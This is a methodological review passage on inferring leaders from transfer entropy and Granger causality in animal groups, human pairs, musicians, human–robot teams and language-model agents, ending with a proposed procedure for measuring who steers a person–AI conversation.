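In a group of 15, an AUC of 0.867 means that about two followers would typically outrank the leader. Basak and colleagues attribute the decline to indirect influence, which a distance limit can't remove because the intermediaries may be just as close. Accuracy also fell in shorter recordings. The longest had 100,000 steps, which would take about five and a half hours to film at five samples a second.

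Nobody knows the true range for real animals, so Basak and colleagues estimate it from the data. They raise the distance limit gradually and look for the point where average transfer entropy falls most steeply. In noisy recordings of 25,000 steps or fewer, this often gave a range that was much too short. A second method, which uses the shape of the whole curve around each distance, worked with as few as 12,000 steps at moderate noise. Both methods assume that influence has a fixed range. If midges do respond to distant neighbours, a tight limit would discard important links.

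*Analysis of Pairwise Interactions in a Maximum Likelihood Sense to Identify Leaders* (2017) combines net transfer entropy with lagged correlation and event timing. It simulated 100 groups of five fish for two minutes each, with one fish in each group that ignored the rest. The AUC was 0.67 for lagged correlation, 0.90 for transfer entropy, 0.85 for event timing and 0.99 for the combination. The paper's figure caption swaps the values for transfer entropy and event timing.

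That figure is an upper limit, and a researcher would do worse in practice. It comes from choosing the best of a huge number of ways to combine the measures, and it assumes that their errors are independent, although all three use the same tracks. The five best simple rules for combining the three results each detected the leader 76% of the time and wrongly labelled 8% of followers as leaders. With four followers per group, that is about one false leader for every three groups.

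The researchers then applied one of these rules to ten groups of five real zebrafish, in each of which one fish had received caffeine. The rule identified the treated fish as a leader in all ten groups. They compared this result with a one-in-five chance of picking the treated fish at random. That figure would be correct if the rule always picked exactly one fish, but it can pick several or none. Caffeine may also make a fish turn more often and more sharply, which could raise its score without making the others follow it. A control group in which one fish is naturally more active than the rest would help separate this effect from leadership.

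### Five fish making a U-turn

An average over a recording shows who had more influence overall, but not when. Crosato, Jiang and colleagues (2017) used local transfer entropy to follow influence from moment to moment in *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish*. They filmed groups of five rummy-nose tetras in a ring-shaped channel 10 cm wide, in ten one-hour trials. The fish could only swim round the ring or turn back, and they made 455 collective U-turns without prompting.

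For each pair, Crosato and colleagues measured how much the difference between the two fish's headings helped predict the target fish's next change of direction, beyond what its last three changes already predicted. They tried delays from 0.02 to 1 second. Average transfer entropy peaked at a delay of 0.12 seconds, which may reflect how quickly the fish react.

Local transfer entropy was small while the school swam steadily and large during U-turns. When a fish turned, the values from fish that had already turned were positive, and the values from fish that had not yet turned were negative. For example, suppose a fish has a 1% chance of turning in the next step. A forecaster who sees that a neighbour has just turned might raise this to 20%. If the fish then turns, the local value is log₂(0.20/0.01), or 4.3 bits. A forecaster who sees a neighbour still swimming the old way might lower the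 chance to 0.5%, and if the fish then turns, the local value is −1 bit. Crosato and colleagues call the negative values misinformative because watching that neighbour would have made the forecast worse.

Averaged over all 455 U-turns, the values followed the order in which the fish turned. The first fish to turn was informative about all the others, and they were all misinformative about it. The last fish was misinformative about those that turned before it. The fish in between were misinformative before their own turn and informative after it.

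This pattern identifies which fish began each U-turn, but so does the order of turning. The pattern is more useful for showing that the first fish turned when its neighbours' behaviour suggested it would not, much like the hidden leaders in the simulated swarm. It does not show that the first fish caused the last one to turn. The last might have copied the fourth, or all five might have reacted at different speeds to something outside the tank. Crosato and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and note that pairwise values cannot show which neighbours a fish responds to. Conditioning on the fish that turned in between would help, although they expect this to be difficult because the interactions are brief.

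The analysis also cannot show whether the same fish usually turns first, because Crosato and colleagues combined the data from all pairs. This gave them millions of samples but treated all the fish as interchangeable. *Speed-mediated properties of schooling* went further and averaged transfer entropy over every directed pair in the group. This average can show whether fish respond to one another more at high speed than at low speed, but it cannot identify a leader because it includes both directions of every pair.

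### Finding the moment when the leader changes

Averaging over time can also hide a leader. Suppose two animals in the two-state model each lead for half of the recording. While A leads, B copies it half the time and otherwise picks one of the two states with equal probability, so transfer entropy is 0.19 bits from A to B and zero from B to A. Then they swap roles. Over the whole recording, B's next state matches A's present state 62.5% of the time, and A's next state matches B's present state equally often. Transfer entropy is therefore 0.05 bits in both directions, which looks like weak mutual influence even though only one animal was leading at any moment.

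In *Detecting intermittent switching leadership in coupled dynamical systems*, Mwaffo, Keshavan and colleagues (2018) look for changes of leader by dividing the recording into short windows. In each window, they add up an individual's net transfer entropy to all the others, and they keep a running total across windows. The total rises while the individual leads and falls while it follows, so a peak marks a switch from leading to following and a trough marks the reverse.

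The window must be long enough to give a usable estimate but short enough that the leader doesn't change within it. Mwaffo and colleagues chose the length by testing different values on data with a known change of leader. The best length was about 1,000 steps for simulated particles and 5 seconds for simulated fish.

| Simulation | True time of switch | Estimated time | Switches detected | False positive rate |
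|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 particles | Step 10,000 | 10,200 | 100% | 0 |
| 3 particles | Step 10,000 | 9,950 | 100% | 0 |
| 10 particles | Step 10,000 | 10,000 | 99% | 0.10 |
| 2 fish | 60 s | 59.1 s | 98% | 0.05 |

These tests were fairly easy, since each leader was unaffected by the other particles and kept its role for at least ten windows. The particles also had little noise, and at high noise levels the method could not distinguish leaders from followers.

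An intermediary can also be mistaken for a leader here. In a chain, the middle animal's running total rises if it influences the last animal more than it is influenced by the first. For example, if the quick follower copies the leader with 90% accuracy and the slow follower copies the quick one with 95% accuracy, the quick follower receives 0.53 bits and sends 0.71, so it would count as a leader although it only passes on what it copies. Mwaffo and colleagues suggest removing the last animal and repeating the analysis, which would show that the quick follower is only a follower.

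They also analysed 39 flights, lasting 0.7 to 4.7 seconds, in which one cliff swallow chased another. Over whole flights, transfer entropy identified the bird in front as the leader in 22, the bird behind in 2 and neither in 15. With quarter-second windows, the method found a possible change of leader in 16 flights. In 11 of those, the whole-flight analysis had identified only the bird in front as the leader.

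Many of these changes may not be real. A window of a quarter of a second contains just 25 samples, while ten bins give 1,000 combinations of states, so chance must have had a large effect on each value. A running total of random numbers also rises and falls, producing peaks and troughs. To exclude some of these, Mwaffo and colleagues ignored any peak or trough without at least two steadily rising or falling values on each side. The earliest change that could pass this rule was at 0.75 seconds, in the third window, and 10 of the 16 changes occurred at exactly that time. The researchers did compare the estimated times with the birds' movements and the videos. A stronger check would be to run the whole procedure on swapped partners and count the changes of leader it finds between birds that never met.

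*Detecting switching leadership in collective motion* (2019) compares different ways of dividing the recording instead of using a fixed window length. It scores each division by how much information flows out from any individual. The score also favors long segments, because chance values are high in very short ones. In tests where the interactions carried plenty of information, the method detected changes of leader with more than 90% accuracy over relatively short periods. In data from a soccer match, the number of times a player led was correlated with possession of the ball. Players may follow whoever has the ball, or they may all be watching the ball itself. Researchers could condition on the ball's position, which is easy to record.

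Changes of leader may be normal in fish. *Modeling and Analysis of Fish Interaction Networks under Projected Visual Stimuli* (2026) found that individual fish led their group for short periods, but that influence was almost evenly shared in the long run. It measured evenness as the entropy of the fish's average shares of influence, divided by the maximum possible entropy. At every strength of visual stimulus, the result was close to 1, the value for perfectly equal shares.

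This measure stays close to 1 until the shares are very unequal. In a group of five where one fish has 30% of the influence and the others have 17.5% each, it is still 0.98. It is also 1 both when every fish leads in turn and when none ever leads. Calculating the entropy within short windows and then averaging it would distinguish these two cases, if the windows held enough data.

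## People acting together: shared tasks, conversation and music

People who carry a table together or play in a quartet respond to one another much as schooling fish do, and researchers have used the same statistics to find out who leads. An advantage of studying people is that an experimenter can tell one of them to lead and afterwards ask all of them who did. But the analysis is harder because much of what people do together is rhythmic, they often move to the same beat, and they anticipate each other, which can make a follower appear to lead.

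### Tilting a tablet together

In *Tilting Together* (Trendafilov, Schmitz and colleagues, 2020), pairs of people steered a virtual ball clockwise along a line on a tablet. The tablet rested on a joint that let it tilt in two directions. The players sat at right angles to each other, and each controlled one direction by moving an index finger up and down. The ball ran smoothly only if their fingers moved a quarter of a cycle apart.

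In the first experiment, 50 pairs followed a circle for 15 one-minute trials. In the second, 24 pairs followed a slowly rotating ellipse for 30 trials and swapped seats after every five. The researchers included the swaps because the ball passed one seat before the other, which might have made the player in that seat more likely to lead.

Nobody assigned a leader, so Trendafilov and colleagues inferred who led and who followed from the net transfer entropy between the two players' movements, using the KSG estimator and about 3,000 samples per trial. They picked out 13 pairs in the first experiment that seemed to have a fairly consistent leader, and five pairs in the second in which the same person seemed to lead from either seat.

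They chose these pairs by looking at the spread of values, not with a statistical test. If the direction were random in each seating arrangement, the same person would appear to lead in both arrangements in about half the pairs, or 12 of the 24. The number of pairs is therefore not evidence of stable roles, though a large gap between the two arrangements in a particular pair might be. Even that gap could reflect a difference in style, because a steadier player, like the replica fish on its regular path, could appear to lead just by being easier to predict.

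Trials with a large difference in transfer entropy between the two directions usually had small errors, while trials with little difference could have small or large errors. Trendafilov and colleagues conclude that clear roles help pairs perform well but are not necessary. Practice could also produce this pattern. Total transfer entropy was low in the early trials, so the difference between the directions had to be small too, and beginners also make the largest errors. Comparing pairs at the same stage of practice would separate the two explanations.

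Across pairs, the best single predictor of error on the circle was transfer entropy from the player in the first seat to the player in the second, which accounted for 20% of the variation. On the ellipse, the best model combined transfer entropy in the same direction with the first player's opinion about who had led. (The paper prints an impossible R² of 3.83 for this model, but the accompanying F statistic implies about 0.32.)

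### Ahead and behind in a rhythm

In a steady rhythm, who is ahead depends on where one starts counting. If each cycle takes a second and B moves a quarter of a cycle after A, B is 0.25 seconds behind A but also 0.75 seconds ahead of A's next movement. Lagged correlation would give equally high peaks at both lags. Choosing the shorter lag doesn't work when two people tap alternately and evenly, because the two lags are then equal.

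Rhythm creates a different problem, because transfer entropy can be above zero between people who ignore each other. Suppose two people each move a finger through four positions (middle, top, middle, bottom) in time with a metronome, ignoring each other, and B is always one step behind A. When A's finger is in the middle, its position doesn't show whether it is rising or falling, but B's position does, because B's finger is at the bottom when A's is rising and at the top when A's is falling. If the calculation uses one past position from each person, transfer entropy from B to A is therefore 0.5 bits, and by the same reasoning so is transfer entropy from A to B. If it uses two past positions of the target, both values drop to zero.

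The false value is largest when the players are a quarter-cycle apart, as the tablet task required, and disappears when they move exactly together or exactly opposite. Trendafilov and colleagues used the speed of tilting instead of position, but a single speed reading is ambiguous in the same way. They don't report the history length or the delay, so readers cannot tell how much of the transfer entropy comes from this ambiguity. Their control paired players at random. Those pairs would not stay a steady quarter-cycle apart, so the control would not remove the false value.

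Total transfer entropy rose with practice and levelled off at about 0.25 bits. The researchers interpret the rise as players learning to coordinate. They may be right, but a similar rise could occur if players merely kept the quarter-cycle more exactly. Net transfer entropy is less affected by this problem because the false part is about the same in both directions. This fits their finding that the players' seats had no significant effect on transfer entropy.

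Evidence about who leads comes from irregularities in the rhythm, because a perfectly regular rhythm contains none. The test is whether B delays the next movement when A is late, and whether A does the same when B is late. Even if one person's delays follow the other's, both may be reacting to something they share. Some players in the first tablet experiment heard the tablet's movement as sound, and transfer entropy averaged 0.24 bits with the sound of a sweeping broom and 0.16 bits with a synthesised violin. The sound seems to have affected how closely the players' movements were related, although both players in a pair heard the same thing.

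### Taking turns to tap

Irregularities are easier to study when people tap, because each tap has a definite time. In *Transfer entropy for synchronized behavior estimation of interpersonal relationships in human communication*, Takamizawa and Kawasaki (2019) asked pairs of men to press keys alternately for five minutes, each matching the interval set by the other. They had no metronome, but both heard a note for every tap. The 24 participants formed 24 different pairs, and each pair completed four sessions, which gave 96 recordings.

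The researchers first tested their method on computer programs with a known balance of influence. Each program's intervals were partly random, averaging one second, and partly a copy of its partner's previous interval. In a pair, the program that copied less was the leader. The table shows the results for 100 simulations of each pairing, with the setting they later used for people.

| Random share of the leader's intervals | Random share of the follower's intervals | Higher transfer entropy from the leader | Significantly higher from the leader |
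|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| 60% | 20% | 100% | 35% |
| 80% | 40% | 96% | 38% |
| 60% | 40% | 85% | 19% |
| 40% | 20% | 84% | 11% |
| 80% | 60% | 74% | 11% |

The sign was usually right, but the result was rarely significant unless the programs were very different. (The significance rates printed for the last two pairings are identical at every setting, so one set is probably a copying error.) When two programs were equally independent, each with 80% random intervals, the method still found a leader in 8% of simulations, and in 44% when the search radius was doubled.

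Transfer entropy was significantly higher in one direction in 61 of the 96 sessions with human pairs (64%). In the simulations, only the most unequal pairing gave a higher rate. Either the people were very unequal partners, despite being told to match each other, or human tapping produces more false leaders than the programs did.

The control makes the second explanation plausible. Takamizawa and Kawasaki tested the difference between the two directions, which is the right quantity, but compared it with data in which they had shuffled the intervals. That test is too lenient if a pair gradually speeds up over the five minutes. They also turned each interval between taps into a smooth cycle before calculating transfer entropy. The position in the cycle depends on when the next tap will come, so the data contain some information about the future, as the interpolated bat flights did.

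In the study, leaders scored higher on a questionnaire about systemizing, the tendency to analyse rules and patterns. But each person took part in eight sessions, so the 61 results come from only 24 people and are not independent. It would also help to know whether the same member of a pair led in all four of that pair's sessions.

### The target, the partner and the conversation

A shared target can mislead the analysis just as a shared leader can. In *Information transfer during dyadic interactions in perceptual decision-making* (Fiorenza and Wibral, 2024), pairs of players used joysticks to collect targets, guided by moving dots that indicated where each target was. Each player could also see the direction and extent of the other's joystick movements. The researchers used a multivariate form of transfer entropy to measure how much information each player received from the dots and from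 their partner.

Fiorenza and Wibral detected a leader and a follower in 26% of pairs and influence in both directions in 68%. They did not assign the leaders, so these percentages show how often the method found a leader, not how often it was right. Pairs collected more targets when transfer entropy from the dots to the players was higher. A model that used only this flow predicted the score better than the two models that included flow between partners. A pair's success therefore does not necessarily come from having a leader and a follower.

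Conversation is harder to analyse because a reply may come many seconds after the remark that prompted it. *Analysis and Design of Social Presence in a Computer-Mediated Communication System* (2021) measured transfer entropy between the keystrokes of people conversing by computer, to assess how strongly they sensed each other's presence rather than to identify a leader. It divided time into 0.1-second steps and used two past steps of each person. Median values in its four conditions ranged from 0.0004 to 0.0023. A history of 0.2 seconds can show whether one person's typing affects the other's rhythm, but it is too short to show who chose the topic.

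Analysts can also choose a method that determines the answer in advance. *Speed, slope, and synchrony* elected a leader for each search-and-rescue team by giving a vote in each pair to the person who tended to advance first. The teams did not choose these leaders themselves. Transfer entropy from the leader was positive in four of the six teams, which suggests that the leader had some influence there. But without values in the other direction, the calculation could not have shown that a follower had more influence.

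### Partners who cannot respond

Nobody knew who was leading in the search teams or in the human pairs that tilted, tapped or used joysticks. A better check is to remove one person's ability to respond to the other. *Unintentional Interpersonal Synchronization Represented as a Reciprocal Visuo-Postural Feedback System* (Okazaki, Hirotani and colleagues, 2015) did this with glasses that blocked the wearer's sight. Twenty-two pairs of women wearing earplugs stood face to face for a minute at a time while cameras recorded the slight swaying of their heads. When only one woman could see, any influence had to run from her partner to her.

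At a distance of 20 cm, lagged correlation gave the correct order. The sighted woman swayed 0.22 seconds after her partner when one member of the pair wore the blindfold, and 0.45 seconds after when the other did. These conditions differ only in which woman was blindfolded, so the difference between the delays gives an idea of their uncertainty. When both women could see, the average delay did not differ significantly from zero. A related autoregressive measure also showed more influence on sighted women than on blindfolded women. At 70 cm, however, the lags were not significant in any condition.

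The blindfolded woman led only in the sense of having more influence. She had no goal and could not see that anyone was following her.

A recording is an even clearer leader, because it cannot respond to the player. Klein, Wood and colleagues (2022), in *Follow the sound of my violin*, asked professional violinists to play along with recordings of two folk pieces. Eight violinists played each piece eight times in a row, for about 90 seconds each time. The researchers tracked the loudness of the recording and the performance in 0.125-second steps and compared them using Granger causality, the linear counterpart of transfer entropy.

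For both pieces, Granger causality was higher from the recording to the violinist than the reverse (p < 0.001). The test treated all 64 performances of a piece as independent although they came from eight people, but the direction it found was correct. In 98.5% of cases, the two sounds also matched best with the recording ahead of the violinist or exactly in time.

With practice, the violinists kept better time with the recording, yet Granger causality from the recording fell. Klein and colleagues suggest that the players were learning the performance and relying more on memory than on what they had just heard. Wood, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Creating a shared musical interpretation*, explain that musicians need to anticipate each other because a player who waits to hear colleagues slow down at the end of a phrase will slow down too late. A low value can therefore mean that the follower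 knows the leader very well. If an experienced group is compared with a new one, the better-coordinated group could appear to have the weaker leader.

Transfer entropy towards a partner that doesn't respond can be above zero, as with the replica fish. In *Plasticity in leader–follower roles in human teams* (Nakayama, Ruiz Marín and colleagues, 2017), people worked with a programmed partner that did not react to their movements. Transfer entropy towards the programmed partner was still 0.010 to 0.012, compared with 0.011 to 0.015 towards the person.

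### Secret leaders in string quartets

Live musicians respond to each other, so an experimenter can assign a leader but cannot ensure that influence runs only one way. Chang, Livingstone and colleagues (2017), in *Body sway reflects leadership in joint music performance*, studied two professional string quartets. Each quartet played 12 pieces it had never rehearsed or performed (Medical Xpress, *String quartets become guinea pigs for a social interaction study*, 2017). Before each performance, the players received confidential sheets assigning one of them to lead and the other three to follow. The followers did not know who was leading.

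The researchers recorded how the players swayed forwards and backwards and analysed the movements with Granger causality. On average, assigned leaders influenced the other players more than followers did, and were influenced less. When the musicians could not see each other, the difference was smaller but still present, even though they could not have been responding to one another's sway. Their sway probably reflected how they were planning to play, which the others could hear. Transfer entropy and Granger causality can therefore detect influence from a movement even when that movement isn't the signal others respond to.

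This is good evidence that the method responds to leadership, because changing the assigned leader changed who had more influence. A permanent difference between the players, such as a louder instrument, would not explain that. But the results come from only eight musicians, and an average difference doesn't mean the method would identify the leader in a given performance. Leaders may also have moved differently. Klein and colleagues cite evidence that assigned leaders exaggerate their bow movements. If leaders also sway more distinctly, their sway may better predict how the other players sway, even when those players respond no more than usual.

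In *Sensorimotor communication in professional quartets*, Badino and colleagues (2014) changed the timing and dynamics of a score and told only the first violinist. They expected influence to flow from that player to the others, but Granger causality from the first violinist's head movements to the others' fell. The researchers conclude that leading a quartet well may depend on sharing information beforehand. The first violinist may also have become harder to follow because the others could no longer anticipate what was coming.

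Other studies use musical convention to identify who should lead. In *Leadership in Orchestra Emerges from the Causal Relationships of Movement Kinematics*, D'Ausilio, Badino and colleagues (2012) recorded conductors and violinists performing Mozart. Experts rated performances more highly when the conductor had more influence on the violinists and the violinists were less coordinated with one another.

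In *Leadership dynamics in musical groups*, Sabharwal, Breaden and colleagues (2024) expected the player with the melody to lead. They tracked musicians' heads in concert videos of a quartet and a quintet and analysed 44 phrases, half with a clear melody and accompaniment and half with several competing melodies. In the phrases with a clear melody, they found more evidence of influence from the melody player to the accompanists than the reverse. They also found many one-way links among the accompanists, but some of these may be false because the tests compared two players at a time and the accompanists were all following the same melody.

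A recent set of recordings could provide a stricter test of transfer entropy. For *Action-related brain dynamics during leader–follower coordination*, Ruuskanen, Avendano-Diaz and colleagues (2026) recorded the hand movements and brain activity of 16 pairs playing a mirror game, in which one person improvised movements and the other copied them. They studied the brain activity that goes with each role. Calculating transfer entropy from the hand movements alone would show how often it identifies the assigned leader in a single recording.

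### Asking people who led

People can influence each other without noticing, so their own accounts are a limited check. Of the 24 women who answered Okazaki and colleagues' questionnaire, 18 were aware of their partner's sway, but none noticed that it was synchronised with their own.

Partners also disagree about who led. In the first tablet experiment, most players named no leader, 18% said they had led, and only 9% said their partner had. So at least half of those who claimed to lead had a partner who did not agree.

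Trendafilov and colleagues compared the answers with the direction of net transfer entropy in the last third of the trials. On the circle, the direction correlated weakly with answers about who had led (r = 0.34). On the ellipse, it did not correlate significantly with those answers, but it did with ratings of how much the partner had helped (r = −0.44), with the apparent leader tending to give a lower rating. Only two of the six comparisons (three questions in each of two experiments) were significant, and they involved different questions, so the support is modest. The players also answered only once, at the end, when they may no longer have remembered who led when.

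Takamizawa and Kawasaki report that the results of their tapping study were consistent with participants' impressions, but none of their ten questions was about who had led. Followers were more likely to regret losing synchrony and to feel happy when they achieved it. The two questions closest to leading and following were about how hard participants tried to keep pace with their partner and how much they focused on maintaining their own rhythm. Takamizawa and Kawasaki report significant differences for four other questions, but not for these two.

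It may be better to ask people whom they followed. *Synchronization and leadership in string quartet performance* (Timmers, Endo and colleagues, 2014) measured how the timing of each player's beats depended on the others' in repeated performances of a Haydn excerpt. The viola depended on the first violin, but the first violin depended on the cello. The players' reports of whom they themselves followed matched these measurements more closely than their reports about colleagues, which tended to name the first violin as leader. The reports about colleagues may have reflected convention, or the start of the piece, where bow movements before the first note showed the first violin leading.

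Leading may also make people feel more in control. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) identified leaders by who moved first over 60 trials. In 17 of 22 pairs, one person moved first more consistently than would happen by chance in 95% of pairs. These leaders reported a stronger sense of agency, the feeling of causing the outcome, and their followers reported a weaker one. But the leaders may simply have been quicker to move, and a person who often moves first could feel in control without affecting what the other does.

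*Motoric signatures to detect original authorship versus cognitive effort* (2026) examined whose words an autistic person types when a partner supports the typing. It calculated transfer entropy between motion sensors on the typer and on the partner's wrist, using lags of 0.1 and 0.2 seconds. These lags suit quick reactions to a movement, but a partner who expects a particular word could anticipate the typer's movements, and the person whose hand moves first may not be the one who chose the letters. Asking the typer would not settle the question if the answer had to come through the same supported typing. A more direct test would be to show the typer something the partner has not seen and ask what it was.

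## Finding out who steers a group of people and AI systems

When one partner is a machine, an experimenter can decide how it behaves, as with the robotic fish, and record everything it does. This should make it easier to check conclusions about who leads. However, few studies have applied transfer entropy to people working with robots or software, and those few are small. Much of the recent work on groups of AI agents includes no people.

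### People with robots and programmed partners

Nakayama and colleagues recruited 40 passers-by beside a polluted canal in Brooklyn. Each person steered a boat along an on-screen map of the canal, stopping to label photographs or to check labels that a partner had written. The partner was a program, but participants believed it was another person. Labeling a new photograph counted as leading. When both jobs were available, one version of the program chose to label a new photograph 70% of the time, and the other version 10% of the time.

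Net transfer entropy between the boats' movements was 0.0026 bits in the direction from program to person when the program was designed to lead (p = 0.026), and was not significant when it was designed to follow (p = 0.107). The first p-value is too low, because the researchers tried 59 time steps and kept the one with the largest effect in each condition. Although the program ignored how the person moved, it chose destinations according to which photographs the person had already labelled, so part of the transfer entropy from person to program may be real influence. Net transfer entropy did not predict how many photographs a pair completed, but leadership in choosing the jobs did.

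Transfer entropy between movements may not identify a machine that sets the goal. In *The Virtual Teacher (VT) Paradigm*, a program specified a pattern of coordinated movement and taught it to people, but transfer entropy from program to person did not differ significantly from transfer entropy in the other direction. The degrees of freedom imply only six participants, so the study could easily have missed a difference.

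Two studies of physical robots measured influence only from the machine to the person. In *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded about 15 minutes of data from six people talking to a wheeled robot with a tablet for a face. A neural network forecast the distance between robot and person a tenth of a second ahead, once using the robot's last two seconds of movement and once using only the last half-second. The difference between the forecasts peaked when the robot finished approaching, after which people tended to step back, and when it began to retreat, when they tended to step forward. But a human operator drove the robot and could see the participant over a video link, so the operator may also have been responding to the participant. The researchers kept only the positive peaks and reported no control with shuffled data, so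 some of the peaks could be random fluctuations.

In *Projecting Robot Intentions Through Visual Cues* (2023), researchers marked by hand when a robot stopped, when a visual signal appeared and when a person picked up an object. Transfer entropy from the signals to the person's picking reached 0.0148, while transfer entropy from the robot never exceeded 0.011. The study concludes that the signals influenced people more. But if the signals and the robot's stops both expressed the same plan, the plan's influence could be attributed to whichever came first.

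### Groups of language models

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) ran 600 groups of ten agents, all copies of the language model GPT-4.1. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl measured synergy, the information about the group's future that agents provide jointly but not separately. Synergy was above zero on average, even after corrections for bias.

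This tests whether a group is coordinated, but it does not identify a leader. It also needs many groups to detect coordination reliably. On the measure that predicts the group's total error, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, and the evidence came from combining hundreds of groups. Every agent also received the same feedback, so anyone looking for a leader among them would have to condition on this common driver.

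Riedl's most useful step for the question of steering was to vary the instructions at random. In groups whose agents had personalities and were told to think about what the others might do, the agents' guesses predicted the group's later error. In the other groups, they did not after correction for trends. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites Riedl's finding that synergy and shared alignment predicted success together, but neither did alone.

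Researchers can also change what one model receives, run it again, and compare its behaviour with and without the supposed influence. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) measures one agent's influence on another by deleting its message or blocking the other agent's access to it inside the network. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) compares how a model writes with a given partner and with a copy of itself. Claude Haiku, for example, drew its partners towards bold type and language for ending the conversation.

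### Conversations

Calculating transfer entropy requires probabilities, which a language model can supply for text. In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026) define semantic transfer entropy as how much worse a model predicts one speaker's next message without the other speaker's earlier messages. In 300 conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to give to charity, it averaged 1.70 bits per token (a word or part of a word) from the persuader to the other person and 0.05 bits the other way. It was higher from the persuader in 98% of the conversations.

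The method therefore nearly always picked out the person assigned to persuade, but this does not mean that the persuader changed anyone's mind. A question makes its answer easier to predict, even if the person answering concedes nothing. In a conversation between a person and an AI assistant, the person would count as steering whenever the assistant answered a request, and the assistant would count as steering whenever it asked for a detail. Goodall and colleagues list three conditions for interpreting the result causally: the conversation's statistical behaviour must stay the same throughout, there must be no hidden common cause, and the language model must capture the relevant dependencies. A planning conversation is unlikely to meet the first condition because it moves from vague ideas to details.

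Strong influence can be undesirable. In 133 sessions of a counselling method that tries to draw out the client's own reasons for change, transfer entropy from therapist to client averaged 1.62 bits in poor sessions and 0.76 bits in good ones.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) examined how often people follow an assistant's suggestions in everyday use. It collected the ChatGPT histories of 300 people, about 825,000 turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. GPT-4o labeled whether each reply ended with a suggestion or question, and whether the person went along with it. People did so in 18.3% of turns and declined in 24.6%, while the remaining 57.1% contained no suggestion. They therefore took up about 43% of the suggestions.

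Going along with a suggestion is weak evidence of being steered. If ChatGPT asked which city somebody lived in and the person answered, the turn counted as successful steering. The person may also have already been about to ask for what ChatGPT suggested. The labels did not cover people steering ChatGPT, and when people checked a sample of the labels, only 75% were correct. Karnam and colleagues also found that conversations with successful steering grew longer, but they counted a conversation as steered if the person followed even one suggestion, and a long conversation has more chances for that to happen.

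Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured how people and a chatbot influenced each other, but did not use transfer entropy. The 266 participants either read a statement against their own view on a controversial topic or debated the topic for at least ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to oppose them. On a five-point scale, the views of those who debated the standard chatbot changed by an average of 0.87 points, barely more than the 0.75 points for those who only read (p = 0.484). The chatbot's position moved 1.19 points, usually towards the person's.

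The participants seem to have changed the chatbot's position more than it changed theirs. The comparison is not quite even, because the participants' change was measured against a control group and the chatbot's was not. A chatbot told to take an extreme position might drift towards the middle in any long exchange, whatever the other side wrote. Having it debate a fixed script would show how much of its change came from the participants.

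### A procedure for one person and one assistant

Suppose a person and an AI assistant plan a two-day conference over 50 turns, and we want to know which of them is steering. The steps below are an inference from the animal experiments and from arithmetic, and nobody has shown that they work for a pair like this.

A workable definition of steering is that either the person or the assistant steers if changing what they write would change which part of the plan the other takes up next. Finding out who makes the final decisions needs a separate analysis, because an assistant could set the order of work while the person makes every choice. Nakayama and colleagues similarly found different results for movement and for the choice of jobs.

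Two people who don't know which session they are reading should then code each message by the topic it steers the work towards (venue, budget or programme). If the assistant answers a question about costs and then proposes looking at venues, the code is "venue", because coding the answer would only record that assistants answer questions. The coders should estimate their error rate separately for each party, because an assistant's reply with headings is easier to code than "fine, what about the other thing?", and unequal errors can make a follower appear to lead.

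The delay must be chosen carefully because the person and the assistant take turns. If each row of data holds the codes for one message from the person and the assistant's reply, the assistant reacts to the person within the same row, but the person reacts to the assistant in the next row. If the person picks each topic at random from three equally likely ones and the assistant always stays on that topic, the two columns of codes are identical. An analysis that predicts each column from the previous row then finds zero transfer entropy in both directions. This can be fixed by predicting every message from the one immediately before it, along with the same party's previous message. Transfer entropy from person to assistant is then 1.58 bits, the maximum for three topics, and transfer entropy in the other direction is zero.

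The log should include everything that both parties can see, including the project brief, calendar entries, emails and web search results, along with the time each party first saw it. It should also include the developer's instructions to the assistant, if the researchers can obtain them.

Some sessions should have an assigned leader. When the person leads, they get a private, ordered list of topics, and the assistant is instructed to follow their lead. When the assistant leads, its suggestions come from a list written beforehand, so it can't adapt to the person. Sessions without a leader show how often the method detects one by mistake. If the method identifies the right leader in 15 of 20 sessions, luck is unlikely to explain the result, since guessing would do at least as well only about 2% of the time.

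Finally, researchers can vary one party's input at random. On a random half of the turns, software replaces the assistant's suggested topic with one drawn at random from the three. If the suggestions make no difference, the person's next message will match the random ones a third of the time. To test the person's influence on the assistant, which can be rerun as the person cannot, researchers can return to a saved conversation, change the person's message and run the assistant several times on each version, because its replies vary.

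### What 50 turns can show

With three categories and 50 turns, the bias formula gives an average transfer entropy of about 0.17 bits between two parties who ignore each other. This figure is rough because there are, on average, fewer than two turns for each of the 27 combinations of codes.

| Categories | 50 turns (bits) | 50 turns, given a shared document with as many states (bits) | 500 turns (bits) |
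|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 2.1 | 0.05 |

The value of 2.1 bits is above the maximum possible value of 2 bits, so 50 turns are far too few for that analysis. Adding a third participant's messages to the calculation raises the value expected by chance as much as adding the document does.

A real influence can easily be smaller than the chance value. If the assistant suggests topics at random and the person takes up one suggestion in five, otherwise choosing at random, the true transfer entropy from assistant to person is 0.055 bits, a third of the chance value. If the person takes up half of the suggestions, it is 0.33 bits. By the same formula, an estimate must exceed about 0.30 bits to be significant at the 5% level, and the net value must exceed about 0.2 bits in either direction.

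Pooling conversations lowers the chance value, but bringing it down to 0.01 bits requires about 870 turns. The conversations that Karnam and colleagues collected averaged six turns, so this would take about 145 of them, perhaps on unrelated subjects. Merging the codes into "stay on this topic" and "change topic" reduces the bias in a single session to 0.03 bits, but loses information about which topic each party wanted.

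The random suggestions make better use of the same session because the analysis estimates one proportion instead of the probabilities of 27 combinations. Of 25 random suggestions, about 8 would match the person's next topic by chance. If the person takes up half of them, about 17 will match. If the person takes up only one in five, about 12 will match, which is harder to distinguish from chance. Over four sessions, however, that rate would produce about 47 matches, compared with 33 expected by chance, a difference of nearly three standard deviations.

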